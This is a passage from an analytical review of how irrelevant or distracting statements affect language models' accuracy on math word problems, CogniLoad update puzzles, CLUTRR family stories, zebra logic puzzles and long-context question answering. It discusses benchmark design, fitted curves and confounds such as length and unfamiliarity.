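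The most likely explanation is that they fitted a different measure. The paper doesn't name the one it used, and the figure it refers to plots all three. Answer errors could produce an exponent of 0.49 because they start much lower. For example, a rise from 12% to 45% is a factor of 3.75 and would fit within the plotted range for Grok-3-Beta. If the fit used answer errors, the exponent describes wrong answers while the accuracies quoted beside it describe faulty derivations, so combining the two would be a mistake.

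The exponent for step errors at depth 5 is close to the 0.11 that the paper gives for depth 2, though the two exponents may not describe the same measure. Whether distractors hurt more at greater depth also depends on the scale used to compare accuracies, which is covered in the later section on separating distraction from complexity.

A power law can't be the true shape of the curve, because an error rate can't exceed 1 and a power of m with a positive exponent grows without limit. The formula also gives an error rate of zero when m = 0, which would mean that every model solves every clean problem. At best, it summarises the curve for m from 1 to 15.

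Other curves would pass through the same two points. Suppose each added distractor has a fixed chance of ruining a solution that would otherwise have been correct. With a 5.7% chance per distractor, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy falls from 43% to 19%, and with a 17% chance, GPT-4.1's falls from 26% to 2%. This curve stays between 0 and 1 and assumes no special effect from having many distractors at once. Zhou and colleagues found that a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, fitted the decline in accuracy with the number of operations very well. That result concerns longer solutions, but a bounded curve would be a better starting point for distractors too.

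### What changes along with m

Every distractor makes the problem longer. The paper prints one two-step problem in several versions. The clean version has 2 statements and about 35 words, while the hard version has 16 statements and about 350 words. The text grows faster than the number of statements because many distractors are long sentences that combine two or three other quantities. One group of distractors forms a chain of five quantities, which is longer than the actual solution. A model that calculates everything as it reads would have far more arithmetic to do in the hard version. GSM-DC has no version that replaces the distractors with neutral filler of the same length.

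The cap on graph size mentioned earlier still left room for up to 15 distractors at every depth in the prompting tests. It has a larger effect on the sets that Yang and colleagues used for training, which they divided into light, medium and hard according to how many distractors the program typically produced at each depth:

| Steps in the solution | Light | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5 or more |
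| 5 | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |
| 10 | 0–1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| 15 | 0 | 1–2 | 3 or more |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 or more |

So a "hard" problem has at least five distractors when its solution takes two steps, but may have only two when it takes twenty. If each step takes about one statement, the minimum share of distractors falls from 71% to 9%. Light problems with 11 or more steps have no distractors. "Hard" problems at two different depths therefore differ in the number and share of distractors as well as in depth. The next section covers tests that vary the share at a fixed length, which avoids part of this problem.

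### Training on distractors

The training experiments do have a clean baseline. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the six models, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps and tested it on problems of up to 22. The table gives step accuracy in per cent. The last column shows results for the same tests as the column before it, but with a guided search added.

| Training problems | Up to 15 steps, clean | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Drop (points) | 16–22 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, with distractors and guided search |
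|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0 | 35.9 | 46 | 13.2 | 15.8 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 3 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 4 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 4 | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 5 | 15.3 | 19.1 |

The model trained only on clean problems lost 46 points when distractors appeared, while the one trained on hard distractors lost 4 and did no worse on clean problems. A simple explanation is that every stated fact in a clean training set belongs in the solution, so a model can do perfectly well by using everything it reads. That habit fails when a problem contains a fact it doesn't need. The 46-point drop may mostly reflect what the training set taught, in which case it is weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text.

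Yang and colleagues conclude that harder distractors make better training material. The hard set gave the best results, but training on the light and medium sets left the model about 13 to 15 points worse on clean problems than training on clean ones did. It's odd that a few distractors do harm when many do none, and the paper doesn't explain it. Until someone repeats the runs, the ranking of the training sets deserves less confidence than the gap between 46 points and 4.

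Training on distractors helped much less with solutions longer than any in the training set. At 16 steps, the model trained on mixed distractors scored 33.3% and the one trained on clean data scored 22.0%. At 17 steps both scored about 21%, and by 22 steps both were near 6%.

Yang and colleagues infer that distractors disrupt calculation as well as the choice of facts. On noisy problems of up to 15 steps, the clean-trained model chose the right path 41.3% of the time but got every step right only 35.9% of the time, so about 13% of its correct paths contained a calculation error. For the model trained on mixed distractors, the figure was 2%. The inference is plausible because the clean-trained model could evidently calculate well on clean problems, but the same breakdown for clean problems would have strengthened the case.

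The guided search in the last column uses a process reward model, a second model that scores unfinished solutions. Yang and colleagues trained it on solutions in which the parser had located the first mistake, with every step before the mistake labeled good and the rest labeled bad. During the search, the main model proposes several next steps, the reward model scores them, and only the best continue. This raised scores by 2.6 to 6.3 points on the longer problems and by 0.5 to 4.3 points on those of up to 15 steps. These gains are relative to the models' ordinary scores, so some of the improvement may come simply from trying several continuations, just as voting over several answers helped in GSM-IC.

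## Changing the share of relevant statements in a puzzle

In GSM-DC and GSM-Infinite, adding distractors always made the text longer. CogniLoad, a puzzle benchmark that Kaiser and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, lets an evaluator change how many statements are relevant while keeping the total number fixed. This rules out length as the cause of a drop in accuracy, but it also means that every added distractor replaces a relevant statement.

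### Following one person through a list of updates

A CogniLoad puzzle describes several people, lists numbered updates for the solver to apply in order, and then asks about one person. Without naming anyone, each update changes some attributes of whoever meets its conditions at that point, such as wearing blue trousers and having last listened to synth music.

The *Dataset Card for CogniLoad Logic Puzzles* prints a complete puzzle with five people and 20 updates, which asks what Carl most recently ate. Ten of the updates apply to Carl and ten apply only to other people. After the eighth, Carl's last meal is pizza. The ninth tells everyone who meets five conditions to eat a burger:

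| Condition in the ninth update | Dennis | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Wears yellow gloves | Yes | No (white) |
| Last listened to ska | Yes | Yes |
| Last ate pizza | Yes | Yes |
| Wears purple trousers | Yes | No (pink) |
| Is at the hacienda | Yes | Yes |

This distractor's conditions match someone else's current attributes. The generator accepts a distractor only if the person in the question fails at least one condition. Carl fails two, so his last meal is still pizza. A solver who overlooked the gloves and trousers would give Carl the burger. None of the later updates would then fit him, so the solver would answer "burger" instead of the correct answer, sushi, which Carl eats in the 16th update.

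Whether an update applies to Carl depends only on Carl's own attributes, so the solver can ignore what happens to the other four people. But the solver can't skip updates by working backward from the question, because ruling out the ninth update requires knowing what Carl is wearing at that point, which depends on the earlier updates.

The distractors also follow the same sentence pattern as the relevant updates, so their wording doesn't distinguish them. *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2026) used similarly hard-to-spot distractors in a different logical task and found that models already struggled to find the relevant evidence among 128 sentences.

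CogniLoad counts an update as relevant if it applies to the person in the question, even if the derivation doesn't need it. Removing three of Carl's ten updates wouldn't change the answer. The 18th and 20th come after his last meal and don't involve food. The sixth is unnecessary because the eighth applies to him either way and then replaces all five of his attributes. So the puzzle has a nominal relevant share of 50%, but the derivation needs only seven of the 20 updates, or 35%.

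### Three settings from cognitive load theory

Kaiser and colleagues based their settings on cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988. The theory starts from the fact that people can hold only a small amount of information in working memory at once. It distinguishes three kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the material and grows with the number of elements a learner must consider together. Extraneous load comes from irrelevant material or poor presentation. Germane load is the effort of building a lasting understanding. According to IEEE's *Cognitive load*, the learning goal fixes the intrinsic load and a person's total capacity is also fixed, so a designer can help mainly by reducing the extraneous load.

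CogniLoad has one setting for each kind of load:

- The difficulty d (1, 3, 5, 7 or 10) stands for intrinsic load. It sets the number of people, the number of attributes each person has, and the maximum number of conditions and changes in an update.
- The number of updates N (20, 50, 100 or 250) stands for germane load, because a longer list requires the solver to keep track of the person for longer.
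- The relevant share ρ (5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 95%) controls extraneous load. The paper's abstract calls it a "distractor-to-signal ratio", which sounds like the reverse, but a high ρ means few distractors.

An evaluator can set d, N and the relevant share separately, but each of them changes several things. Raising d makes the updates longer and more complicated. At a relevant share of 50%, raising N from 20 to 250 adds 115 relevant updates and 115 distractors. Kaiser and colleagues also warn that N is only a proxy for germane load, and that "load" in a language model means computational limits rather than human working memory. Load is hard to measure even in people, and according to IEEE, researchers rely mostly on participants' own ratings. I would treat cognitive load theory as the inspiration for the three settings, not as an explanation of the results.

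### The effect of length

Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 reasoning models on all 140 combinations of the settings. They gave 13 models with openly available weights 100 puzzles per combination, or 14,000 in total. The other nine, including all the OpenAI and Google models, got 10 per combination, or 1,400 in total. For each model they then fitted a logistic regression:

Pr(correct) = σ(β₀ + β_d·d + β_N·log₁₀N + β_ρ·ρ + β_ρ²·ρ²)

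Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The β's are the coefficients fitted for that model, and ρ is a fraction, so 50% is 0.5. The squared term lets accuracy fall and then rise as the relevant share increases.

Accuracy declined with both difficulty and length for every model. GPT-5 solved all but one of its 280 puzzles at d = 1 and 82% at d = 10. Kaiser and colleagues call length the dominant constraint. Based on the fitted coefficients, length had a larger effect than difficulty in 13 of the 22 models over the ranges they tested. The other nine are mostly weaker models, which made many mistakes even on the shortest puzzles.

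The table shows accuracy in per cent at each length. The last two columns are about the longest puzzles only.

| Model | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 250 | Ran out of tokens (% of puzzles) | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 76 | 9 | 84 |
| o3 | 99 | 98 | 94 | 68 | 7 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 82 | 21 | 77 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 91 | 61 | 14 | 80 | 71 |
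| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55 | 35 | 32 | 29 | 5 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 97 | 87 | 56 | 27 | 5 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89 | 66 | 48 | 27 | 2 | 27 |

Kaiser and colleagues capped the puzzle and response together at 32,768 tokens and scored responses that hit the cap as wrong. They put empty responses in the same category. At N = 250, these responses account for most of the apparent collapse of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Pro scored lower than the much weaker Flash-Lite, but it gave a wrong answer on only 10 of 350 puzzles and ran out of tokens on 268. The puzzles it finished were probably easier than average, so its 88% accuracy on them doesn't show that it was better than GPT-5. But its overall score of 21% mainly reflects how much it wrote before answering.

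Random guessing would get about 19% right on average over the five difficulty levels, because each attribute has only d + 1 possible values, or three when d = 1. In the puzzle about Carl, where d = 5, each attribute has six. Two of the DeepSeek models scored 27% at N = 250, which is not far above the average for guessing. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 33, 28, 19, 14 and 11% as d increased, while guessing would have scored about 33, 25, 17, 13 and 9%.

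The regression also estimates the length at which each model would solve half the puzzles, with the other settings at their averages. This is about 70 updates for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and 105 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. For GPT-5 it is 383, well beyond the longest puzzles in the test, so that figure depends on the fitted curve continuing in the same way. Stronger models have come out since, but *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that frontier models struggled on conceptually simple long-context tasks as the researchers raised the difficulty along several separate scales.

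### The dip in the middle

For most models, accuracy was lowest when 25 to 50% of the updates were relevant. As the relevant share rose, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97% to 89%, then rose to 91%. Kaiser and colleagues call this a U-shaped response. Other researchers found a steep early fall when they varied the mix of documents, and a later section covers that result.

How much of a U there is depends on the model. These are the accuracies, in per cent, at the two ends of the range:

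| Model | Few updates relevant | Nearly all relevant | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38 | 53 | +15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 61 | 64 | +3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84 | 86 | +2 |
| o3 | 93 | 88 | −5 |
| GPT-5 | 97 | 91 | −6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 59 | 45 | −14 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 47 | 32 | −15 |

GPT-5 was tested on 200 puzzles at each share of relevant statements. That is enough to establish its 8-point fall, but the 2-point recovery is well within the margin of error of about 6 points. o3 scored 89% in the middle of the range and 88% at the end, so it didn't recover.

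The squared term improved the fit for 18 of the 22 models. This shows that accuracy doesn't follow a straight line on the regression's scale, but it doesn't show that accuracy recovers after falling. For example, Phi-4-reasoning-plus has a highly significant squared term even though its accuracy finished 14 points below where it started. The fitted curves also reach their lowest point at a higher relevant share than the raw averages do, above 50% for half the models. A parabola is symmetric, so fitting one to a steep fall followed by a weak recovery can shift the lowest point to a higher share.

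The dip causes a problem for one of the paper's summary statistics, which is meant to give the smallest relevant share at which a model still solves half the puzzles. Kaiser and colleagues say that a small value indicates robustness to distractors. Phi-4-reasoning-plus has the smallest value, 16%, but its fitted accuracy is falling when it crosses 50%, so the model does better than 50% below that share and worse above it. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the published value of 53% marks the point where accuracy rises back above 50%. Ranking models by this statistic would be misleading, because accuracy is falling at one model's value and rising at the other's.

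### Why more distractors can mean higher accuracy

At N = 20, raising the relevant share from 5% to 25% reduces the distractors from 19 to 15 and increases the relevant updates from 1 to 5. Accuracy falls even though there are fewer distractors, probably because following a person through five changes is harder than following them through one. An evaluator who treated this setting as a measure of distraction would therefore get the direction of its effect wrong. At N = 100, the same setting raises the relevant updates from 5 to 95.

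After the dip, many models improve as the relevant updates increase further, which extra steps can't explain. In the conference version, Kaiser and colleagues attribute the curve's shape to two competing effects whose balance varies by model. A higher share of relevant updates leaves fewer distractors to filter out but more changes to track.

That is reasonable, but it isn't enough to produce a dip. Suppose a solver has a 2% chance of mishandling each relevant update and a 1% chance of mishandling each distractor, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. With 20 updates, it would solve 81% of puzzles at a relevant share of 5%, 74% at 50% and 67% at 95%. If distractors were riskier, accuracy would rise with the relevant share instead. Whatever the two chances are, accuracy moves in only one direction as the share increases, so a dip requires something that makes a mixture harder than either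 extreme.

Models may sometimes assume an update is relevant or irrelevant instead of checking, though this is my conjecture. When 95% of the updates are irrelevant, a model that assumes an update doesn't apply will usually be right. When 95% are relevant, the opposite assumption is just as safe. Near 50%, either assumption would be wrong about half the time. If the conjecture is right, models should make more errors on whichever kind of update is rarer.

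Models may also be using a shortcut when ρ is high. A solver could ignore all the conditions, find the last update in the list that changes anyone's food, and answer with that food. If relevant and distracting updates are evenly shuffled, that update applies to the person in the question about 95% of the time when ρ is 95%, so this shortcut alone would beat GPT-5's 91% at the high end. In the puzzle about Carl, where ρ is 50%, it gives "taco", which is what Jesse ate. Models evidently don't rely on the shortcut much, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored only 64% at the high end, but even occasional use would contribute to the recovery.

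The dip is clearest at N = 20, where the stronger models almost never ran out of tokens, so the token cap can't be its main cause. At N = 100, the strongest models score between about 93 and 97% whatever the relevant share. At N = 250, most curves are flat or rise gently. Part of this flattening is unavoidable, because a model near 100% or near the guessing rate has little room to vary. But GPT-5 and o3 are at neither limit at N = 250. If tracking changes were their main difficulty, they should get much worse as the number of relevant updates rises from about 13 to about 238, but the strongest models improve slightly at the high end. For them, the number of updates to check seems to matter more than the number that apply.

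The conference version adds an analysis of how the settings interact, which the first version had left for future work. In 17 of the 22 models, difficulty and length together did more harm than their separate effects would predict. Kaiser and colleagues also report that difficulty amplifies the harm from distractors. However, ρ changes distractors and relevant updates together, so an interaction between d and ρ could equally come from the relevant updates. GPT-5 and o3 showed no detectable interactions, which the researchers consider consistent with handling the different loads almost separately. But GPT-5 made only 105 errors in total, 84 of them at N = 250, so the regression had very little data for detecting an interaction.

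### Comparing puzzles with equally many relevant updates

CogniLoad's settings do allow a better comparison than changing ρ at a fixed length. Three combinations of length and relevant share contain exactly five relevant updates, and another three contain exactly five distractors:

| Kept constant | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 relevant updates | ρ = 25%, 15 distractors | ρ = 10%, 45 distractors | ρ = 5%, 95 distractors |
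| 5 distractors | ρ = 75%, 15 relevant | ρ = 90%, 45 relevant | ρ = 95%, 95 relevant |

At N = 50, 100 and 250, a test can hold the number of relevant statements at 25 and add distractors, or hold the number of distractors at 25 and add relevant statements. If accuracy stayed level as distractors were added, the extra distractors would be harmless. If accuracy fell faster with added distractors than with added relevant statements, an extra distractor would reduce accuracy more than an extra reasoning step.

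Kaiser and colleagues report averages over the settings, not accuracies for these six combinations, but their regression allows rough estimates. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B at average difficulty, it predicts 87, 71 and 52% along the first row and 89, 78 and 61% along the second. Adding 80 distractors would lower this model's accuracy by about 35 percentage points, and adding 80 relevant updates would lower it by about 28. A distractor would therefore lower accuracy roughly as much as a relevant update, which makes sense if the main work is checking whether each update applies.

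These predictions could be well off, because the equation assumes that ρ has the same effect at every length, but the dip flattens as puzzles get longer. The real accuracies would show whether the predictions hold for each model. However, with 10 puzzles per combination, the OpenAI and Google models would have only 50 puzzles in each cell, even after pooling all five difficulty levels.

Length also varies in this comparison. The puzzle with 95 distractors has five times as many updates as the one with 15, and the solver has to remember the person's attributes across much longer gaps between relevant updates. CogniLoad has no version that replaces the extra distractors with neutral filler, so a fall along the first row could come from more updates to rule out or just from more text.

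## Irrelevant clues in logic puzzles and proofs

In CogniLoad, a solver must track a person's changing attributes to tell whether an update matters. Most logic puzzles describe a fixed situation, so a solver can often dismiss an irrelevant clue by its topic alone. Even so, irrelevant clues have lowered models' accuracy on such puzzles. The clues may mislead the models or give them more to process, but it is also possible that the models had rarely encountered puzzles with useless clues.

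### Noise in family stories and proofs

Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, tested the language models of the time on short stories about families. Given that Alice is Bob's mother and Jim is Alice's father, for example, a model had to work out that Jim is Bob's grandfather. These facts form a chain from Jim to Alice to Bob. The researchers added noise facts that differed in how they attached to the chain:

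- **Supporting** facts attach at both ends: "Carol is Alice's sister. Jim is Carol's father."
- **Irrelevant** facts attach at one end: "Dana is Bob's wife."
- **Disconnected** facts don't attach at all: "Erik is Fay's brother."

Supporting facts aren't strictly distractors, because a solver could reach the answer through Carol.

Rule-based proofs allow the same three kinds of addition. Suppose the task is to prove that Rex is an animal, given that Rex is a dog and every dog is an animal. The rules "every dog is a mammal" and "every mammal is an animal" provide a second route. "Every dog has a tail" applies to Rex but doesn't help prove that he is an animal, and "every oak is a tree" has no terms in common with the proof. Unlike the oak rule, QMFOL's near-copies of real rules share properties with the proof.

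These are some of the CLUTRR results, in per cent:

| Model | Training stories | No noise | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | Clean | 58 | 76 | 70 | 49 |
| BERT with an LSTM | Clean | 67 | 66 | 55 | 50 |
| Graph network | Clean | 100 | 24 | 51 | 80 |
| LSTM with attention | Same noise as in the test | – | 67 | 51 | 57 |
| Graph network | Same noise as in the test | – | 98 | 93 | 96 |

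The LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text in order, did better with supporting or irrelevant facts than without them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences contained useful hints, such as a person's gender. The models received placeholders instead of names, so the sentence about Bob's wife could help a model determine whether Bob is Jim's grandson or granddaughter.

After training on clean stories, the graph network's score fell from 100% on clean stories to 24% on stories with supporting facts. It received the facts as a diagram instead of text, so misreading can't explain the drop. When it trained on stories with supporting facts, it scored 98%, so it could evidently handle the extra facts, but training on clean stories had taught it a method that worked only without them. The text models didn't improve consistently when trained on noisy stories.

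### A small zebra puzzle

A zebra puzzle describes a row of houses and lists attributes that the solver must assign to the residents. The name comes from a 1962 puzzle that asked who owns the zebra. With N houses and M categories of attributes, there are (N!)^M possible grids (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026, *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*), and the clues rule out all but one.

Bruun and Smart (2025), in *MultiZebraLogic*, print an example with two houses and three categories, or 2×3 for short. One resident is a nurse and the other a police officer. One reads fantasy and the other romance, and one does bouldering while the other plays handball. That makes (2!)³ = 8 possible grids. The puzzle has five clues, two of which are "red herrings", the researchers' term for irrelevant clues:

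| Clue | What follows | Grids left |
|---|---|---|
| The police officer lives to the left of the nurse | The police officer is in house 1 | 4 |
| The handball player is not in house 2 | The handball player is in house 1 | 2 |
| The romance reader is in house 2 | The fantasy reader is in house 1 | 1 |
| The person with glasses is not in house 1 | The nurse wears glasses, which aren't in the grid | 1 |
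| The handball player knows that snails are molluscs | Nothing about the grid | 1 |

### Extra clues that help

A true clue about the grid itself can make a puzzle easier even when the solution doesn't depend on it. Take three houses in a row, with a baker, a nurse and a teacher who own a cat, a dog and a rabbit:

1. The baker lives somewhere to the left of the nurse.
2. The dog owner lives next to the nurse.
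3. The cat owner lives immediately to the right of the teacher.

Clue 1 allows three orders. Baker–nurse–teacher fails because nobody lives to the right of the teacher. Teacher–baker–nurse fails because the cat and the dog would both have to be in house 2. That leaves baker–teacher–nurse, with the rabbit, the dog and the cat in that order.

If the clue "The teacher lives in house 2" is added, the baker must be in house 1 and the nurse in house 3, and clues 2 and 3 place the pets, so the solver no longer has to try out any orders.

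The justification test that Yang, Chen and Sattler use to define noise would count the extra clue as noise. The solver still needs all three original clues to fix the grid, so the extra clue belongs to no minimal set that proves the solution. Yet it saves work by supplying a result that the solver would otherwise have to find by elimination.

An evaluator can't know in advance which route a solver will take, and so can't know whether a redundant clue about the grid will help. A clue about something outside the grid is the safe choice. Bruun and Smart's red herrings mention at most one attribute from the solution. "The nurse has been to Canada" rules out no grids, whereas "The nurse owns the cat" could. A generator must also avoid using the same outside attribute twice. If another clue placed the person who has been to Canada in house 3, the two clues together would locate the nurse.

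### MultiZebraLogic

Bruun and Smart published house-themed puzzles in nine Germanic languages and tested a theme based on Danish open sandwiches. Their generator uses 14 types of real clue, including "next to", "not between" and "two houses between", and eight types of red herring. It adds real clues until only one grid fits them, then deletes any that aren't needed to rule out other grids.

To measure the effect of red herrings, they gave sandwich puzzles to OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, with 100 puzzles in each of 18 sizes. They generated every puzzle with five red herrings and then removed four or all five, so the real clues stayed the same. These are the accuracy drops, with one standard error:

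| Puzzle size | Red herrings | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all sizes | 1 | 0.9 ± 0.3 |
| Average over all sizes | 5 | 3.2 ± 0.7 |
| 4×5 | 5 | 15 ± 7 |

The averages are small partly because o3-mini solved the small puzzles easily with or without red herrings. The 4×5 drop is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 29 points. But five sizes showed drops of more than two standard errors, and fewer than one would be expected by chance. The researchers treated the two conditions as independent samples, although both contained the same puzzles. Comparing them puzzle by puzzle would probably have given a more precise estimate.

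Unclear wording is unlikely to explain much of the drop. One red herring mentioned someone who likes watching football, which a reader could confuse with playing football, an attribute in some puzzles. The clue and the attribute appeared together in about 11% of 4×5 puzzles. Even if the confusion had made o3-mini fail every affected puzzle it could otherwise solve, it would account for only about 6 of the 15 points. The problem probably didn't arise in the sandwich theme, and the researchers have since replaced the clue.

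Bruun and Smart conclude that red herrings can be "a simple alternative to increasing puzzle size for reasoning models", but their results support a weaker claim. Red herrings made hard puzzles harder but had little effect on puzzles that o3-mini found easy. They also had no clear effect on GPT-4o mini, a non-reasoning model, at the 2×3 size. With five red herrings, it solved 36% of those puzzles, a drop of 6 ± 7 points. Its accuracy could have fallen much further, and the red herrings probably outnumbered the real clues, since three real clues were enough to solve the printed example.

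Puzzle size has a much larger effect than red herrings. Skaisgiris and colleagues tested a small open-weight model, the 4-billion-parameter instruct version of Qwen3, on puzzles without red herrings. It solved 98% of those with fewer than a thousand possible grids, but only 6% of those with more than ten billion. Some of that drop may come from a 4,096-token cap on its output. Larger puzzles also take people much longer. According to Hugging Face's *ZebraLogic*, a 2×2 puzzle takes about 15 seconds, a 3×3 a minute and a half, and a 4×4 10 to 15 minutes.

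The effect may be weak partly because these red herrings are easy to identify. Every puzzle lists its attributes at the top, so a solver can discard any clue that mentions something unlisted. A larger grid, by contrast, increases the number of arrangements to consider. An evaluator could add red herrings to make a 4×5 puzzle somewhat harder, but adding them to a 2×3 puzzle wouldn't make it as hard as a 4×5 one.

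Bruun and Smart also overstate the effect of red herrings in saying that these can fully account for their puzzles being harder than those in *ZebraLogic* (2025), an earlier English benchmark. The model o3-mini solved 88% of the large *ZebraLogic* puzzles but only 42% of Bruun and Smart's 4×5 puzzles. Adding 15 points for red herrings brings 42% up to 57%, which leaves a gap of 31 points. Differences in clue types, puzzle sizes or the required answer format may explain the rest.

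### Clean 8×8 puzzles that models found easier

BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a 2025 collection of difficult reasoning tasks from Google DeepMind, includes 200 zebra puzzles. According to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the 5×5, 6×6 and 7×7 puzzles contain distracting clues, but the 8×8 ones don't, because adding them would have made the text too long.

In the benchmark's results, the top models did better on the clean 8×8 puzzles than on smaller ones with distracting clues. Size should have had the opposite effect, since a 7×7 puzzle has about 8 × 10²⁵ possible grids and an 8×8 puzzle about 7 × 10³⁶. Guessing should also favor the smaller puzzles, because the answer is something like one person's position, which a guesser would get right one time in five on a 5×5 puzzle and one time in eight on an 8×8.

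The creators suggest that the models had previously seen puzzles without irrelevant clues. This is plausible, because programs that generate zebra puzzles usually remove unnecessary clues. The generator in *The Bicameral Model* (2026), which supplies both training and test puzzles, deletes clues until removing any other would allow a second solution. A model trained on such puzzles could learn that every clue matters.

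A clean puzzle has only clues that are needed to solve the full grid, but some of them may be irrelevant to the question. Fixing all 64 cells of an 8×8 grid can take more than 50 clues, while finding one person's position may take far fewer. Clean puzzles may therefore contain many distractor facts in the strict sense.

Gema and colleagues ran the same puzzles on OpenAI's o3 at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. More reasoning clearly raised accuracy only on the 8×8 puzzles. Distracting clues may have cancelled the benefit of extra reasoning on the smaller ones, but larger grids also need more reasoning. The researchers estimate that filling in an 8×8 grid takes at least 6,400 tokens, compared with 2,500 for a 5×5. If the benchmark divides its puzzles evenly, it also has only 50 of each size, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

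### Unfamiliar puzzles or distracting clues

BIG-Bench Extra Hard can't separate the effect of distraction from that of unfamiliarity, because its puzzles without distracting clues are also the ones in the familiar format. Removing the distracting clues from the 7×7 puzzles would show how much those clues hurt performance at a fixed size. But it would also make the puzzles more familiar, so the cause would remain unclear. Bruun and Smart's comparison has the same problem, although two of its details help separate the two effects.

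Five red herrings lowered o3-mini's accuracy about four times as much as one did (the ratio has a standard error of one). This suggests that each added red herring lowers accuracy further, whether through distraction or extra work. If the change in format were the only problem, the first red herring should cause most of the drop, because it already breaks the rule that every clue matters.

o3-mini did about as well on sandwich puzzles as on the classic house puzzles. It solved 42% of the 4×5 sandwich puzzles, 33% of the Danish house puzzles and 40% of the English ones, each with a standard error of 5 points. Unfamiliar subject matter evidently didn't hurt it much. The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of unfamiliar clues, since all three sets contained five red herrings.

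If red herrings do harm because they look useful, those that resemble real clues should do more harm than remarks about snails. Bruun and Smart found no type that hurt o3-mini's performance more than the others, but they estimated the effects of up to 22 clue types from 100 puzzles of each size, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Training on distractors tests more directly whether unfamiliarity causes the drop in performance. The graph network in CLUTRR recovered almost completely after training on noise, and in GSM-DC the model trained on hard distractors lost 4 points instead of 46. A similar test with zebra puzzles wouldn't require retraining a large model, because the MultiZebraLogic release includes 128 training puzzles at each of two sizes, all with red herrings, for use as worked examples. An evaluator could show a model some of these examples, with the red herrings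 in one condition and without them in another, and compare the drops. Unfamiliarity would be the likelier cause if the examples with red herrings removed most of the drop, and distraction or extra work would be likelier if the drop remained.

### Results from 2026

Most published results with irrelevant clues come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do much better. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* lists a score of 74.4% for Google's Gemma 4 31B, but this score covers the whole benchmark, so it doesn't show how well the model handles the distracting clues in the zebra puzzles.

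Skaisgiris and colleagues (2026) used only puzzles without irrelevant clues, but their system shows how a solver can be built around the assumption that every clue matters. A language model translates each clue into a formal constraint, and a conventional program then finds the grid. With this help, the 4-billion-parameter hybrid version of Qwen3 solved 51.5% of the puzzles with more than ten billion possible grids, compared with none on its own. Before solving, the system checks that there are as many constraints as clues and prompts the model to add any that are missing. A red herring provides no constraint, so unless the model leaves it out of the count, the system will prompt the model for a constraint that the puzzle doesn't contain.

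## Changing the mix of documents while length stays fixed

Adding red herrings to a zebra puzzle also makes it longer. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) kept the length fixed by replacing some irrelevant passages with equally irrelevant ones on the question's topic. Accuracy fell steeply with the first replacements and much more slowly after that.

### One useful passage among a thousand

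Each test has a question, a passage that contains the answer, and enough irrelevant passages to fill the context to a set length, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The irrelevant passages have 100 to 150 tokens each, so the longest contexts hold about a thousand of them. They come in three grades:

- **Repeated filler** consists of "The grass is green. The sky is blue. The sun is yellow" and so on, over and over.
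- **Random passages** come from Wikipedia articles on any subject.
- **Related passages** come from a keyword search of Wikipedia for the question. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini checked them, and the researchers removed any that contained the answer.

Related passages are ordinary encyclopedia text, so most should count as distractor facts. But the check covered only the right answer, so a passage that supports a different answer could have stayed in as a rival statement.

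The setting p is the share of irrelevant passages that are related. The rest are filler in one series of tests and random in the other. p differs from the distractor share defined earlier, which is about 99.9% in the longest contexts whatever the value of p. Changing p changes only the kind of distractor, while the number of relevant passages, the number of distractors and the length stay constant. In CogniLoad, by contrast, removing distractors meant adding relevant updates, which makes its U-shaped response harder to interpret.

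Three of the four question sets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA) mostly ask for single facts. A model that finds the right passage can nearly copy the answer from it, so these sets test finding evidence more than reasoning from it. HotpotQA tests reasoning somewhat more because its questions require combining facts.

### Most of the loss comes early

The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, in per cent except for the last column. At p = 1% and 10%, the other irrelevant passages are filler.

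| Model | All random | All filler (p = 0) | p = 1% | p = 10% | All related (p = 100%) | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.5 | 55.5 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.5 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.5 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 0.63 |
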